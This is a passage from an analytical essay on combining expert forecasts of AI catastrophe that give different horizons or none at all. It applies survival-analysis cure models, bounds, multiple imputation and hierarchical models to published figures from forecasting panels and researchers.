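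Putting that figure on the same curve as the 3 percent that specialists gave for extinction by AI this century in the 2022 tournament would make the curve fall from 21.5 percent in 2030 to 3 percent in 2100, which is impossible for a cumulative probability. The drop occurs mainly because the two groups of experts were forecasting different events, though differences between the groups can explain some of it.

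In the Delphi study, "catastrophic" can mean more than a million deaths (about one person in eight thousand), more than 100 billion dollars in damage even if no one dies, or a loss that is hard to count, such as the global collapse of democracy. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these thresholds may not be equally severe and that experts may have had different kinds of harm in mind. If two experts both said 20 percent for 2030, one could have been thinking of a pandemic and the other of a financial crash.

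The study also covers 24 kinds of risk and gives 18 of them at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. A compiler can't add these probabilities because the categories overlap. For example, an AI that helps someone make a biological weapon could count as both a dangerous capability and a weapons risk. The compiler could still include the 21.5 percent forecast in an aggregate for 2030 if the other forecasts used the same definition of catastrophe and assumed no new safety measures.

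### What exclusion costs

Leaving out undated forecasts can bias an aggregate if the people who omit dates have different beliefs from those who give them. The 2020 version of Aird's database has nine estimates of catastrophe from AI. Four cover about a century and average 5 percent, using the midpoint of any range. The other five give no period and average 22 percent, using the middle of the three figures Stuart Armstrong gave in an interview. The median is 5 percent for the dated estimates and 10 percent for the undated ones.

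Nine estimates are too few to tell how much of that gap comes from greater worry and how much from longer periods or different events. The comparison is also fragile. Including two estimates for the century that were added to the database later, one of them Tallinn's, doubles the dated average to about 10 percent.

Dated and undated forecasts are likely to differ somewhat. Forecasting tournaments require a date, so practised forecasters probably supply a large share of the dated numbers, and in the 2022 tournament the superforecasters were much less worried than the AI specialists. Company heads and well-known researchers more often answer a question on stage or in a podcast, where nobody asks for a time period. But the undated forecasts also vary widely. In the table of 39 people, they include those of Eliezer Yudkowsky at over 95 percent and the physicist Max Tegmark at over 90, as well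 as the investor Marc Andreessen at 0 and the AI researcher Yann LeCun at under 0.01.

The size of the bias depends on what the people who gave no date would say if someone asked them about the aggregate's horizon. Call their average answer x, and let u be their share of all forecasters. Let d be the average of the dated forecasts and e the average of the undated ones. Measured against the average of what everyone believes about that horizon,

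error from leaving them out = u × (d − x),

error from including them unchanged = u × (e − x).

An aggregate for 2050 might combine dated forecasts averaging 8 percent with undated ones averaging 20 percent, where two in five forecasters gave no date. If the undated forecasters would average 12 percent for 2050, leaving them out makes the aggregate 1.6 points too low, and including their 20 percent makes it 3.2 points too high. The two errors are equal in size if that average is 14 percent. Excluding the undated forecasts is more accurate below 14 percent, and including them unchanged is more accurate above it, but only because those forecasters would then expect most of the danger before 2050.

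Nobody knows x, so the compiler can't correct the bias from the published numbers alone. But he can publish a list of every forecast he left out, with the speaker, the percentage, the date of the statement and the question it failed. He can also warn readers not to take the result for the view of the field, with a label such as "By 2100, from one forecaster; 36 others had no usable end date". If most of the people listed run AI companies, readers will also know whose opinions are missing, and the compiler will know whom to ask for a date.

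## How can one undated forecast be turned into a dated one?

The expert who said "20 percent" and the others on the compiler's list of exclusions may never reply to him. He can still estimate what she would say about 2050, but he has to add a model of when the danger comes. Most of the usable models come from medicine, where researchers combine studies that followed patients for different lengths of time.

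### From one date to another

The easiest case is a forecast with a date that doesn't match. Suppose someone gives a 10 percent chance of catastrophe in the next ten years, and the aggregate covers twenty-five. If the hazard rate is constant, humanity has a 90 percent chance of getting through any ten years. Twenty-five years are two and a half such periods, so the forecast becomes

1 − 0.9^2.5 = 23 percent.

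In general, a probability p₁ over t₁ years becomes 1 − (1 − p₁)^(t₂/t₁) over t₂ years. Multiplying 10 percent by 2.5 gives 25 percent, which is slightly too high.

The converted figure is accurate only if the hazard is close to constant. On the invented curve, converting the 2 percent for 2030 gives 11 percent for 2050 and 31 percent for 2100, but the curve's actual values are 8 and 15 percent. The conversion can also be checked against real forecasts. In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel for the probability of an AI catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity. The table compares the experts' median answers for the later dates with conversions of their answers for 2030.

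| AI progress | 2030, median | 2050, median | 2050, converted | 2100, median | 2100, converted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 0.4% | 2% | 1.3% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 5.3% | 10% | 15% |

The converted figure for 2050 is very close to the experts' median if progress is rapid, but less than half of it if progress is slow. With slow progress, the hazard rate implied by the medians more than doubles after 2030, presumably because the dangerous systems don't exist yet. In both scenarios the rate falls by about half or more after 2050. Moving a forecast by a few years is therefore fairly safe, but a forecast for 2030 is not a reliable basis for working out one for 2100.

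### No length of time to enter

Medical researchers often write the constant-hazard assumption in another form. With a constant hazard rate h, the accumulated hazard over a time t is h × t, so −ln(1 − p) = h × t. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

cloglog(p) = log(t) + log(hazard),

where cloglog(p), the complementary log-log, is short for ln(−ln(1 − p)). NICE (2014), which advises England's health service on treatments, includes this form in its guide to combining drug trials. *Comparative Efficacy of Medical Treatments for Chronic Heart Failure* shows it in use. For each group of patients, the analysis enters the share who had the event and the mean or median time that the trial followed them. This gives a yearly rate for each group, so long and short trials become comparable.

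The two dated forecasts above give the same hazard, about 1.05 percent a year. The logarithm of the hazard is −2.25 − 2.30 = −4.55 for 10 percent in ten years, and −1.33 − 3.22 = −4.55 for 23 percent in twenty-five years.

For the expert's undated 20 percent, the left side is −1.50, but the compiler has no value for t. He has one equation with two unknowns, so any t he picks will produce an answer.

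| Period he assumes for the 20% | Hazard rate | Resulting probability by the end of 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 2.2% a year | 41% |
| 100 years | 0.22% a year | 5.2% |
| 1,000 years | 0.022% a year | 0.5% |

If she meant that the catastrophe has a 20 percent chance of ever happening, the equation cannot be used, because the period is infinite and the constant hazard would have to be zero, which has no logarithm.

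Medical researchers can sometimes compare treatments without knowing t. In *Network meta-analysis on the log-hazard scale, combining count and hazard ratio statistics*, Woods, Hawkins and Scott (2010) use a lung-disease trial in which 7 of 361 patients on a placebo died, against 2 of 358 on a combination of two drugs. The accumulated hazards are 0.0196 and 0.0056, so the drugs appear to cut the hazard by about 70 percent, though with so few deaths this could easily be chance. Because both groups were in the same trial, log(t) is the same for both and cancels out of the comparison, which requires only that one group's hazard is a fixed multiple of the other's. Two experts who each say "20 percent" without a date have no shared period, and a compiler who wants a probability for 2050 needs more than a ratio.

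Woods and colleagues convert results because leaving out studies that report a different statistic could bias the analysis. Leaving out undated forecasts could bias a compilation of forecasts too. But a trial that reports a death count normally also reports how long the trial lasted, whereas an undated forecast gives no time period.

### A share and a timetable

A constant hazard can't represent "20 percent, ever", but the mixture cure model can. It belongs to survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long it takes for an event to happen. Putter and Andersen (2026), in *No cure for cure models*, trace it to early work by Boag and by Berkson and Gage. The model divides patients into those who are cured, and will never relapse however long doctors follow them, and those who will relapse at some point. Nobody can tell in advance which group a patient belongs to. If π is the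 cured share and Sᵤ(t) is the chance that an uncured patient has not relapsed by time t, the chance that a patient picked at random has not relapsed by then is

S(t) = π + (1 − π) × Sᵤ(t).

The probability of a relapse by time t is F(t) = 1 − S(t). Writing p for the share who will ever relapse (1 − π) and G(t) for the chance that one of them has relapsed by time t (1 − Sᵤ(t)) gives

F(t) = p × G(t).

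Statisticians call p the incidence and G the latency, as *Dynamic Prediction in Mixture Cure Models* does. In the AI version of the model, possible futures take the place of patients. A catastrophe happens at some point in 20 percent of them and never in the rest. The expert's eventual probability is exactly p, or F(∞). The compiler still needs G, which rises from 0 to 100 percent over time.

Forecasters sometimes give both the probability of an event and its likely timing if it happens. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely AI is to cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050, and when the event would happen if it did. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance of such an event and, if it happens, even odds that it comes by 2035. Multiplying the two gives a probability of about 31 percent by 2035.

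Medical researchers usually have the opposite problem from the compiler's. They can see when patients relapse, but have to guess p from where the curve seems to flatten out. Putter and Andersen show how badly this can go wrong by simulating 5,000 patients, none of whom is cured, with a hazard that rises and falls in waves. When the simulated study ends during the first lull, standard tests wrongly indicate that some patients are cured, and the model estimates their share at about 55 percent. When it ends during the second lull, the tests give the same wrong result, and the estimated share is 25 percent. A compiler who takes p from the expert avoids this mistake, but he can't check her number against the record either, because even a century without a catastrophe might only be a lull.

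Putter and Andersen object mainly that cure models ignore what else can happen to people. They discuss 1,406 leukaemia patients who had received bone marrow transplants, of whom 154 relapsed and 343 died without relapsing. Older patients were more likely to die of something else before they could relapse, which makes them look more likely to be cured in the cure model. Similarly, a nuclear war may come first in some of the futures without an AI catastrophe. The compiler should check whether the expert has allowed for this. If she means "20 percent, provided nothing else destroys us first", and something else has a 10 percent chance of doing so, then her probability of an AI catastrophe is 18 percent.

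There is also a second kind of cure model, which spreads out the accumulated hazard instead of the probability:

F(t) = 1 − exp(−θ × Q(t)).

Here Q(t) is the share of the hazard that falls before time t, and θ is the total hazard, which is 0.223 for an eventual probability of 20 percent. Statisticians developed this promotion time model to describe cancer, where any one of many surviving cells can start a new tumour. It suits an expert who sees many separate dangers, while the mixture model suits one who expects a single transition to go well or badly. If 40 percent of the timing distribution falls before 2050, an eventual probability of 20 percent becomes 8 percent by 2050 in the mixture model and 8.5 percent in the promotion time model. The choice of model matters much more for pessimists, since an eventual 95 percent becomes 38 percent in the mixture model and 70 percent in the promotion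 time model.

### Taking the timing from AGI forecasts

If nothing short of AGI can cause the catastrophe, a compiler can get most of G from forecasts of AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a two-part forecast that the LEAP panel made in April and May. Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. They then gave the year in which they expect this to happen, if it does. AGI here means a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

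The median expert gave an 80 percent chance of AGI before 2100. If it does arrive by then, the median year is 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Multiplying each of these by 80 percent gives the overall chance of AGI by each date:

| By | If AGI comes before 2100 | Overall chance of AGI | Catastrophe, at 20% given AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% | 4% |
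| 2050 | 50% | 40% | 8% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% | 12% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% | 16% |

The last column applies if the expert meant "20 percent if somebody builds AGI" and if the catastrophe follows AGI immediately or not at all. Her 20 percent then becomes 8 percent by 2050 and 16 percent by 2100. If she herself gives AGI a 90 percent chance of arriving by 2050, the 2050 figure is 18 percent.

If she meant an eventual probability, the compiler needs the share of AGI's total probability that falls before 2050, which depends on how likely AGI is to arrive after 2100. The panel wasn't asked about that, but he can work out the two extremes. If AGI is certain to arrive eventually, the share is 40 percent, and her 20 percent again becomes 8 percent. If AGI has no chance of arriving after 2100, the share is 40 / 80, or half, and the result is 10 percent. If she meant 20 percent this century, the result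 for 2050 is also 10 percent, because half of the century's chance of AGI falls before then.

A delay between AGI and the catastrophe lowers all of these figures. If the delay is ten years, a catastrophe by 2050 requires AGI by 2040. Drawing a straight line between the panel's dates of 2039 and 2050 gives an overall chance of AGI by 2040 of about 22 percent. The conditional 20 percent chance of catastrophe then becomes a 4 percent chance by 2050. The next table gives the results for every reading.

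| What "20 percent" means | By 2050, no delay | By 2050, ten-year delay | By 2100, no delay | By 2100, ten-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI is built | 8% | 4% | 16% | 15% |
| Ever | 8–10% | 4–5% | 16–20% | 15–19% |
| This century | 10% | 6% | 20% | 20% |

On the panel's timeline, how the forecast is read changes the 2050 figure by only about 2 percentage points. A ten-year delay changes it by about 4 points, and replacing the panel's timeline with a 90 percent chance of AGI by 2050 raises it by 8 to 10. A compiler who can ask the expert only one question should therefore ask when they expect AGI.

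The same method gives a range for forecasts whose period starts with an event, such as Paul Christiano's forecast of a 50 percent chance of catastrophe within ten years of building powerful AI. If powerful AI means roughly what the panel means by AGI, and the catastrophe can come at any point in those ten years, his forecast converts to between 11 and 20 percent by 2050.

A compiler can also take the timing from dated forecasts of catastrophe, which avoids guessing the delay. In the LEAP forecasts of a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity, the median for 2050 is half the median for 2100, whether AI progress is slow or rapid. An expert's 20 percent for this century would again become 10 percent by 2050. The agreement is only weak support, since both sets of forecasts come from the same panel. For 2030 the scenarios differ, with 0.8 percent if progress is slow and 2 percent if it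 is rapid. The forecasts also stop at 2100, so they don't show how much of an eventual probability comes later.

### Why the product is approximate

The panel's 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050 is a product of two medians, and the median expert on one part of the question may not be the median expert on the other. Imagine a panel of three:

| Expert | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | AGI by 2050 |
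|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| B | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| C | 95% | 20% | 19% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 20% |

The medians of the two parts are 80 and 50 percent, as in the real panel, and their product is 40 percent. But the median of the three experts' own probabilities for 2050 is 20 percent. The error in the real panel is probably smaller, and someone with the individual answers could avoid it by multiplying each expert's two answers first and then taking the median.

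A worse problem is that the expert may not share the panel's timeline. People who think AGI is very dangerous may also tend to expect it soon, since both beliefs are reasons to work on AI safety. Suppose half of a group give AGI a 90 percent chance of arriving by 2050 and a 30 percent chance of ending in catastrophe if it arrives, and the other half give 10 percent for each. Their probabilities of catastrophe by 2050 are 27 and 1 percent, which average 14 percent. Multiplying the group's average chance of AGI by 2050 (50 percent) by its average chance that AGI ends in catastrophe (20 percent) gives only 10 percent. If the undated forecasts come mostly from people like the first half, converting them with a typical panel's timeline will make them too low.

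The date also depends on how AGI is defined. Under the LEAP question, AGI exists only once a product is on sale at a limited price and most of the panel agrees that it is AGI. A company could lose control of an equally capable system before selling it to anyone, so the panel's date for AGI may be later than the start of the danger.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, compares forecasts made with different methods and definitions. (Language models wrote most of the draft, and the researchers directed and checked it.) Prediction markets and models based on computing power give central dates in the 2030s, well before the AI Impacts survey's dates of 2047 for machines that can do every task and 2116 for machines that can do every job. If catastrophe would follow AGI at once, a 20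 percent chance of catastrophe given AGI becomes a 10 percent chance by the date when AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. That date could be in the 2030s, in 2047, around 2058 on the LEAP panel's figures, or in 2116.

Sarma and colleagues advise governments to use AGI forecasts to build scenarios rather than plan around a single date. Similarly, a compiler can convert the expert's number using an early, a middle and a late timeline. The choice of timeline doesn't matter if the aggregate hardly changes, but if it changes a lot, the compiler should publish all three results.

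### Recovering a date from the expert's reasoning

Some experts give no date for a forecast but explain how they arrived at it. In July 2023 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, told an interviewer that he got "around, like, 20 per cent" for the probability of an AI catastrophe. He reportedly based this on several inputs, including a 50 percent probability that AI reaches human-level capability within a decade, and a probability above 50 percent that AI itself or people using it would then turn the technology against humanity at scale.

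Those two inputs already multiply to more than 25 percent, so at least one other factor must have brought the result down. Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, published a few weeks earlier, suggests what it may have been. He proposes a poll of experts on four statements, all of which assume that society and its regulations don't change in any relevant way:

- A: within ten years, we will know how to build a superhuman AI at a cost that a midsize company can afford.
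- B: given A, someone will deliberately instruct such an AI to do something catastrophic.
- C: given A, someone will instruct one in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- D: even if A and then B or C happen, existing defences will protect us.

The probability of catastrophe is then approximately

P(A) × (1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))) × (1 − P(D)).

The middle factor is the chance that B or C happens, assuming they are independent. Bengio doesn't give his own values there. If A has a probability of 50 percent, the chance of B or C is 60 percent, and existing defences have a one in three chance of working, the result is 20 percent.

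If Bengio used this formula for his 20 percent, the compiler can recover part of the horizon. Only A has a date, and it is a deadline for knowing how to build the AI. The 20 percent is then the probability that people know how to build superhuman AI by mid-2033 and that a catastrophe follows, perhaps years later. It leaves out catastrophes from systems that arrive after 2033. If a catastrophe can come only from superhuman AI, then

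F(2033) ≤ 20 percent ≤ F(∞).

If any catastrophe from those systems comes within about seventeen years of the deadline, Bengio's probability of catastrophe by 2050 is at least 20 percent.

To estimate how much higher it is, the compiler can divide the 20 percent by the 50 percent for A, which gives a 40 percent chance of catastrophe once superhuman AI exists. In the FAQ, Bengio also gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 20 years for superhuman intelligence. If the remaining 5 percent splits evenly between earlier and later dates, his interval implies a 97.5 percent chance of superhuman intelligence by 2043. Multiplying that by 40 percent gives a 39 percent chance of catastrophe by 2043, assuming that harm follows at once and that the danger is the same whenever superhuman AI arrives. A compiler who knew only the headline figure, took it as conditional on AGI and used the LEAP panel's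 timeline would have written down 8 percent for 2050.

The 39 percent isn't Bengio's forecast either. His four statements assume that regulation is absent, but he might well expect it within twenty years, in which case a later arrival would be less dangerous. His list of catastrophes also includes severe damage to human rights and democracy, so the number wouldn't belong in an aggregate of extinction forecasts. But his reasoning rules out 8 percent for 2050, unless the harm takes decades to arrive.

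A dated forecast also depends heavily on the timeline. He writes that ChatGPT and GPT-4 led him to shorten his range for superhuman intelligence from 20–100 years to 5–20 years. If the earlier range was also a 95 percent interval, the same 40 percent danger would have given less than a 1 percent chance of catastrophe within ten years.

### Derived figures

A converted forecast combines the expert's view of the danger with someone else's view of the timing. She might reject the result, so a compiler shouldn't print "8 percent by 2050" next to her name as though she had said it. An honest entry would read: "8 percent by 2050, derived from an undated 20 percent; assumes she meant 'if AGI is built'; AGI timing from the LEAP panel, spring 2026; no delay." A reader who disagrees with the timeline can then redo the calculation.

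If the forecaster has published her own timeline, the compiler should use that instead, as with Bengio. He should check that it is from about the same time as her forecast and refers to the same kind of AI, because someone who expects "AGI" in 2030 may mean a much less capable system than the one she considers dangerous. The result is still a derived figure. She may think the danger depends on when AGI arrives, in which case she would have given a different answer if asked about 2050 directly.

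The possible error is larger when the original forecast, p, is higher. In the mixture model, a mistake of 10 percentage points in G shifts the result by a tenth of p, which is 2 points for an expert who says 20 percent and a tenth of a point for one who says 1 percent. The compiler can therefore use almost any timeline to convert a sceptic's forecast, and effort is better spent on choosing timelines for the pessimists.

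Converting many forecasts with one timeline also means that any error in the timeline shifts them all in the same direction and doesn't average out. If twenty people say "20 percent" and the compiler multiplies each answer by the LEAP panel's 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050, every converted forecast is 8 percent. If the panel's figure should have been 80 percent, all twenty are 8 points too low.

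## How can undated forecasts enter an aggregate without a guessed date?

A compiler who converts every undated forecast with one AGI timeline relies on a single guess about timing. Statisticians with missing data often avoid relying on a single guess. They can treat the 2050 figure that an expert never gave as a missing value, like a blank survey answer, and choose a method based on how much they are willing to assume about the experts who gave no figure.

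Suppose an aggregate for 2050 has ten forecasters. Seven give dated forecasts of 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 10 and 15 percent, which average 6 percent. The other three give 20, 25 and 50 percent with no date.

### Bounds

If the three mean eventual probabilities, each one's probability for 2050 is somewhere between 0 and the number she gave, because F(T) ≤ F(∞). The mean for all ten is lowest if all the danger they see comes after 2050, and highest if it all comes before:

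lowest mean = (7 × 6 + 0) / 10 = 4.2 percent

highest mean = (7 × 6 + 20 + 25 + 50) / 10 = 13.7 percent.

If a share u of the forecasters give no date, and the dated and undated forecasts average d and e respectively, the mean lies between (1 − u) × d and (1 − u) × d + u × e. The width of this range is u × e, which here is 0.3 × 31.7 = 9.5 points.

Economists call this approach partial identification, and Charles Manski did much to develop it. Horowitz and Manski (1995) point out that when some people don't answer a survey, researchers usually can't calculate the population's average without untestable assumptions about the missing answers, but they can still calculate bounds on it. The lecture notes *Partial Identification* use the example of houses, some of which never go on the market. At one extreme none of those houses would have sold, and at the other all of them would have, so the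 range is as wide as the share of houses that stayed off the market. If the three forecasters had given no forecasts, the range here would be 30 percentage points wide, from 4.2 to 34.2 percent, but their undated numbers narrow it by more than two thirds.

Asking more people doesn't narrow the range if the averages and the share of missing dates stay the same. For election polls, Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, propose a margin of error that covers both random sampling error and the possible bias from people who don't respond. Counting only the bias, a compiler who reports 6 percent (the dated forecasts only) could be 7.7 points too low, and one who reports 13.7 percent could be 9.5 points too high. The midpoint of the range, 8.95 percent, can't be off by more than 4.75 points, so it is the safest single figure for someone who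 assumes nothing about timing, though not necessarily the most likely one.

The same 13.7 percent is the lowest possible mean for the probability that a catastrophe ever happens, because the seven dated forecasters must put that probability at least as high as their figures for 2050. A mixed pool can therefore give a minimum for the eventual probability. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that 26 percent of the researchers in AI Impacts' 2024 survey gave at least a 25 percent chance, combining all three versions of the extinction question. The versions with a time limit or a named cause are narrower than the general one, so if the respondents were consistent, at least 26 percent of them put the eventual probability at 25 percent or more. This result does not give a minimum for the probability by 2050.

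The median has tighter bounds. If all three missing values are 0, the median of the ten is 2.5 percent, and if they are 20, 25 and 50, it is 8 percent. It would still be 8 percent if they were all 100, because the median depends only on which side of the middle they fall on. AI Impacts used this property to check whether dropouts could have distorted its 2023 results. Even if the least worried people had all dropped out or skipped the extinction question, the true median would be at about the 45th percentile of the recorded answers, which is still 5 percent. The geometric mean of odds is much worse here, because a single forecast of 0 makes the pooled forecast 0. For the ten forecasters, it ranges from 0 to 8.3 percent.

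### When the bound reverses

The upper limit of 13.7 percent also holds if the three mean "this century", because 2050 comes before 2100. It holds if they mean "if somebody builds AGI", provided that nothing short of AGI can cause the catastrophe. It fails if they mean a period that ends before 2050. Someone who says "20 percent" and means the next ten years must put the probability by 2050 at 20 percent or more, so her range is 20 to 100 percent instead of 0 to 20.

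If all three mean the next ten years, the mean for the group lies between 13.7 and 34.2 percent. If only the person who said 50 percent means that, it lies between 9.2 and 18.7 percent. A compiler who can't rule out any of these readings has to report 4.2 to 34.2 percent, and so learns nothing about the mean from the three forecasts. The bounds on the median don't change.

Short periods are a real possibility. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes Jacob Coxon's claim that AI's builders believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade". Hinton's 10 to 20 percent usually circulates without a date. But according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026), he told the BBC that a 10 percent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate". If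 he holds both views at once and his 20 percent is an eventual probability, his figure for 2050 lies between 10 and 20 percent, not between 0 and 20. (He was agreeing to a number put to him, and added that nobody knows how to estimate it.)

Other people's dated forecasts can also set a minimum for a later date. Klainerman lists a reported forecast by Marcus Williams of 70 percent within three years, which implies at least 70 percent by 2050 if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Geoffrey Irving's undated 50 percent implies at most 50 percent by 2050 if he means an eventual probability, and at least 50 percent if he means the next few years.

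### Multiple imputation

A compiler who wants a single figure with some evidence behind it needs to know what share of an eventual probability usually falls before 2050. Call this ratio r = F(2050) / F(∞). He could multiply every undated forecast by the average r, but the result would look as certain as if the three had given the 2050 figures themselves. The statistician Donald Rubin's method, multiple imputation, fills the gap many times with different plausible values. For undated forecasts it would work like this:

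1. Find people who gave both a probability for 2050 and an eventual one, and work out r for each of them.
2. Draw a new list of ratios from theirs, of the same length and with repeats allowed. This allows for the chance that the original list isn't typical.
3. For each undated forecast, draw one ratio from the new list and multiply the forecast by it.
4. Pool the completed set of forecasts.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, then average the pooled results.

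The ratio should come from each person's own answers. The Forecasting Research Institute estimated AI's share of all catastrophic risk this way, calculating a ratio for each respondent and then taking the median. Dividing one group median by another can give a ratio that matches no member's answers.

Suppose five people gave both figures, with ratios of 10, 30, 40, 50 and 90 percent. The table shows five rounds and leaves out step 2 to keep the example short.

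| Round | "20 percent" becomes | "25 percent" becomes | "50 percent" becomes | Mean of all ten | Median of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 12.5% | 5% | 6.8% | 5.5% |
| 2 | 18% | 7.5% | 20% | 8.8% | 6.8% |
| 3 | 10% | 2.5% | 15% | 7.0% | 5.5% |
| 4 | 6% | 22.5% | 25% | 9.6% | 6.0% |
| 5 | 2% | 10% | 45% | 9.9% | 5.5% |

The average of the five means is 8.4 percent, and the average of the medians is 5.9. Rubin's rule for the uncertainty of the combined result is

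T = W + (1 + 1/m) × B,

where m is the number of rounds. SAS's *The MI Procedure* defines W as the average of the variances within the completed sets, and B as the variance of the results between them. For the means in the table, W is 6.8 and B is 2.1, so T is 9.3 and the standard error is about 3.1 points. The software developers amices include the share of the total variance that comes from missing data among their standard diagnostics, and here it is 27 percent.

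W measures how much the result might change with a different sample of forecasters. A compiler who only wants to know what these ten people think can drop it, which leaves a standard error of 1.6 points from the missing dates. Most medical uses need both parts. *Descriptive statistics after MI* reports a mean waist circumference of 100.44 centimetres from 20 completed data sets, but the average variance within those sets understates the uncertainty because it omits the variation between them.

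The method assumes that people who give no date spread their probability over time the same way as people who give one. They can be more worried overall, because the compiler keeps their own probabilities and borrows only the timing. But the assumption is hard to check, because few surveys ask for both an eventual probability and dated ones. LEAP's forecasts, for example, stop at 2100. In the 2020 survey of 75 researchers, however, about half of the average eventual probability fell within fifty years.

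The Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 adversarial collaboration suggests that the ratio varies a great deal. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, breaks down the two groups' thousand-year forecasts by period for the same broad set of bad outcomes.

| Period | Concerned group, median | Sceptics, median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
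| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| The whole thousand years | 40% | 30% |

If a thousand years counts as "ever", the concerned group puts about 88 percent of its eventual probability before 2100, and the sceptics put about 25 percent. An undated forecast of 20 percent would become 17.5 percent by 2100 with the first ratio and 5 percent with the second. These ratios are rough because they are calculated from medians and each group had only 11 members. The sceptics' medians for the three separate periods add up to 39.6 percent, but their median for the whole thousand years is 30 percent.

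Borrowing ratios only from similar people would help, but it isn't obvious what "similar" should mean. Matching people by the size of their eventual probability would hardly separate these two groups, whose medians were 40 and 30 percent. Matching them by AGI timelines wouldn't work well either, because both groups thought that AI better than people in over 95 percent of economically relevant fields would probably exist by 2100, with medians of 88 and 90 percent. They differed sharply on when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median year was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Many sceptics expected that important jobs would still need people, that robotics would progress slowly, or that people would decide not to use powerful AI widely. A compiler who knows only that someone said "20 percent" can't tell which group that person resembles.

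### A hierarchical model

Multiplying by r makes sense only if the expert means an eventual probability. A hierarchical Bayesian model can treat her meaning as one more unknown. It gives each expert i her own mixture cure curve, Fᵢ(t) = pᵢ × Gᵢ(t), with her own eventual probability and timing. Every number she states is a noisy reading of that curve at some horizon T:

log-odds of the statement = log-odds of Fᵢ(T) + error.

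The error covers rounding, mood and careless wording. The model is also hierarchical, meaning that it assumes the experts' curves vary around a common average and estimates both the average and the variation from all the statements together. The curve for an expert with only one statement therefore depends heavily on the other experts' curves.

When a forecast has no date to fix T, the model needs a prior, which is a probability for each possible meaning of the forecast, assigned before anyone looks at the number. The compiler might give "ever" 50 percent, "this century" 30 percent and "the next ten years" 20 percent. He can also include the reading that the forecast is conditional on AGI being built, by dividing the expert's eventual probability of catastrophe by her probability that anyone ever builds AGI.

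A very small version shows how the calculation works. Suppose 70 percent of experts hold the invented curve (8 percent by 2050 and 20 percent ever), and the other 30 percent hold a steeper one (20 percent by 2050 and 45 percent ever). An undated number means either "ever" or "by 2050", and the prior for "ever" is 60 percent. An expert says "20 percent", and there is no error. Either she holds the invented curve and means "ever", with a weight of 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, or she holds the steeper curve and means "by 2050", with a weight of 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. So there is a 78 percent chance that she holds the invented curve, and her expected probability for 2050 is

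0.78 × 8 + 0.22 × 20 = 10.7 percent.

The result is 8.5 percent with a prior of 90 percent for "ever", and 17.5 percent with a prior of 10 percent. We can't tell from her statement which prior is right, because she would have given the same number under either reading. Another thousand undated forecasts wouldn't help, unless the compiler already knew what share of the forecasters held each curve.

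To learn the prior from data, he would need people who first gave an undated number and then gave numbers for 2050, 2100 and all time. He would also need at least three or four dated answers from many of the experts, to distinguish the shape of a curve from noise, and some repeated answers to measure the noise itself. Repeating a question is easier with language models than with people, who remember what they said. Kauk put the undated question to every model five times at each reasoning setting, and got 3,220 valid answers from 3,330 attempts.

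No model of this kind seems to have been published for forecasts of AI catastrophe with different horizons. Kauk's analysis includes a closely related mixed model to test whether newer language models agree more with one another, but all the answers in it are to one undated question, so it has no horizons to compare. The survey in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) combines whole probability curves, built from the dates by which experts saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of various advances, but these are forecasts of when AI will reach certain levels, not of the harm it might do.

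*Probability aggregation in time-series* (2014) may offer the nearest method, a hierarchical model for groups whose members update their forecasts rarely and at different times. It estimates a hidden group probability that drifts from day to day, allows bias to vary with experts' self-rated expertise, and handles days with no forecasts. But the dates in the model are the days on which people make forecasts, whereas undated forecasts leave out the period they cover. The model's calibration step is also hard to apply to a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

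*Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) describes an older survey whose format would suit a hierarchical model. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence, or ticked "never". Someone who gives a year for 50 percent and ticks "never" for 90 places her eventual probability between 50 and 90 percent, and also gives one point on her curve of probability over time. A survey about catastrophe would need lower percentages, since many people would tick "never" at 50.

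### Leaving the figures out, or pooling them separately

Leaving out the three undated forecasts gives a mean of 6 percent. The compiler can present this as the view of the seven who gave dates without assuming anything about the other three, but presenting it as the view of all ten assumes that those three would also average 6 percent for 2050. *Partial Identification* calls this assumption "missing-at-random", and it shrinks the range to a single point. Since the three average 31.7 percent without a date, the assumption implies that only 19 percent of the danger they see comes before 2050. That could be true of people like the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration, but hardly of people like the concerned group.

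The compiler could also pool the undated forecasts separately and publish their average beside the dated one. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists figures from eleven well-known people without saying what period they cover, and that list could serve as such a pool. If each range is counted at its midpoint and "more than 80 percent" as 80, the median is 20 percent and the mean is about 41 percent.

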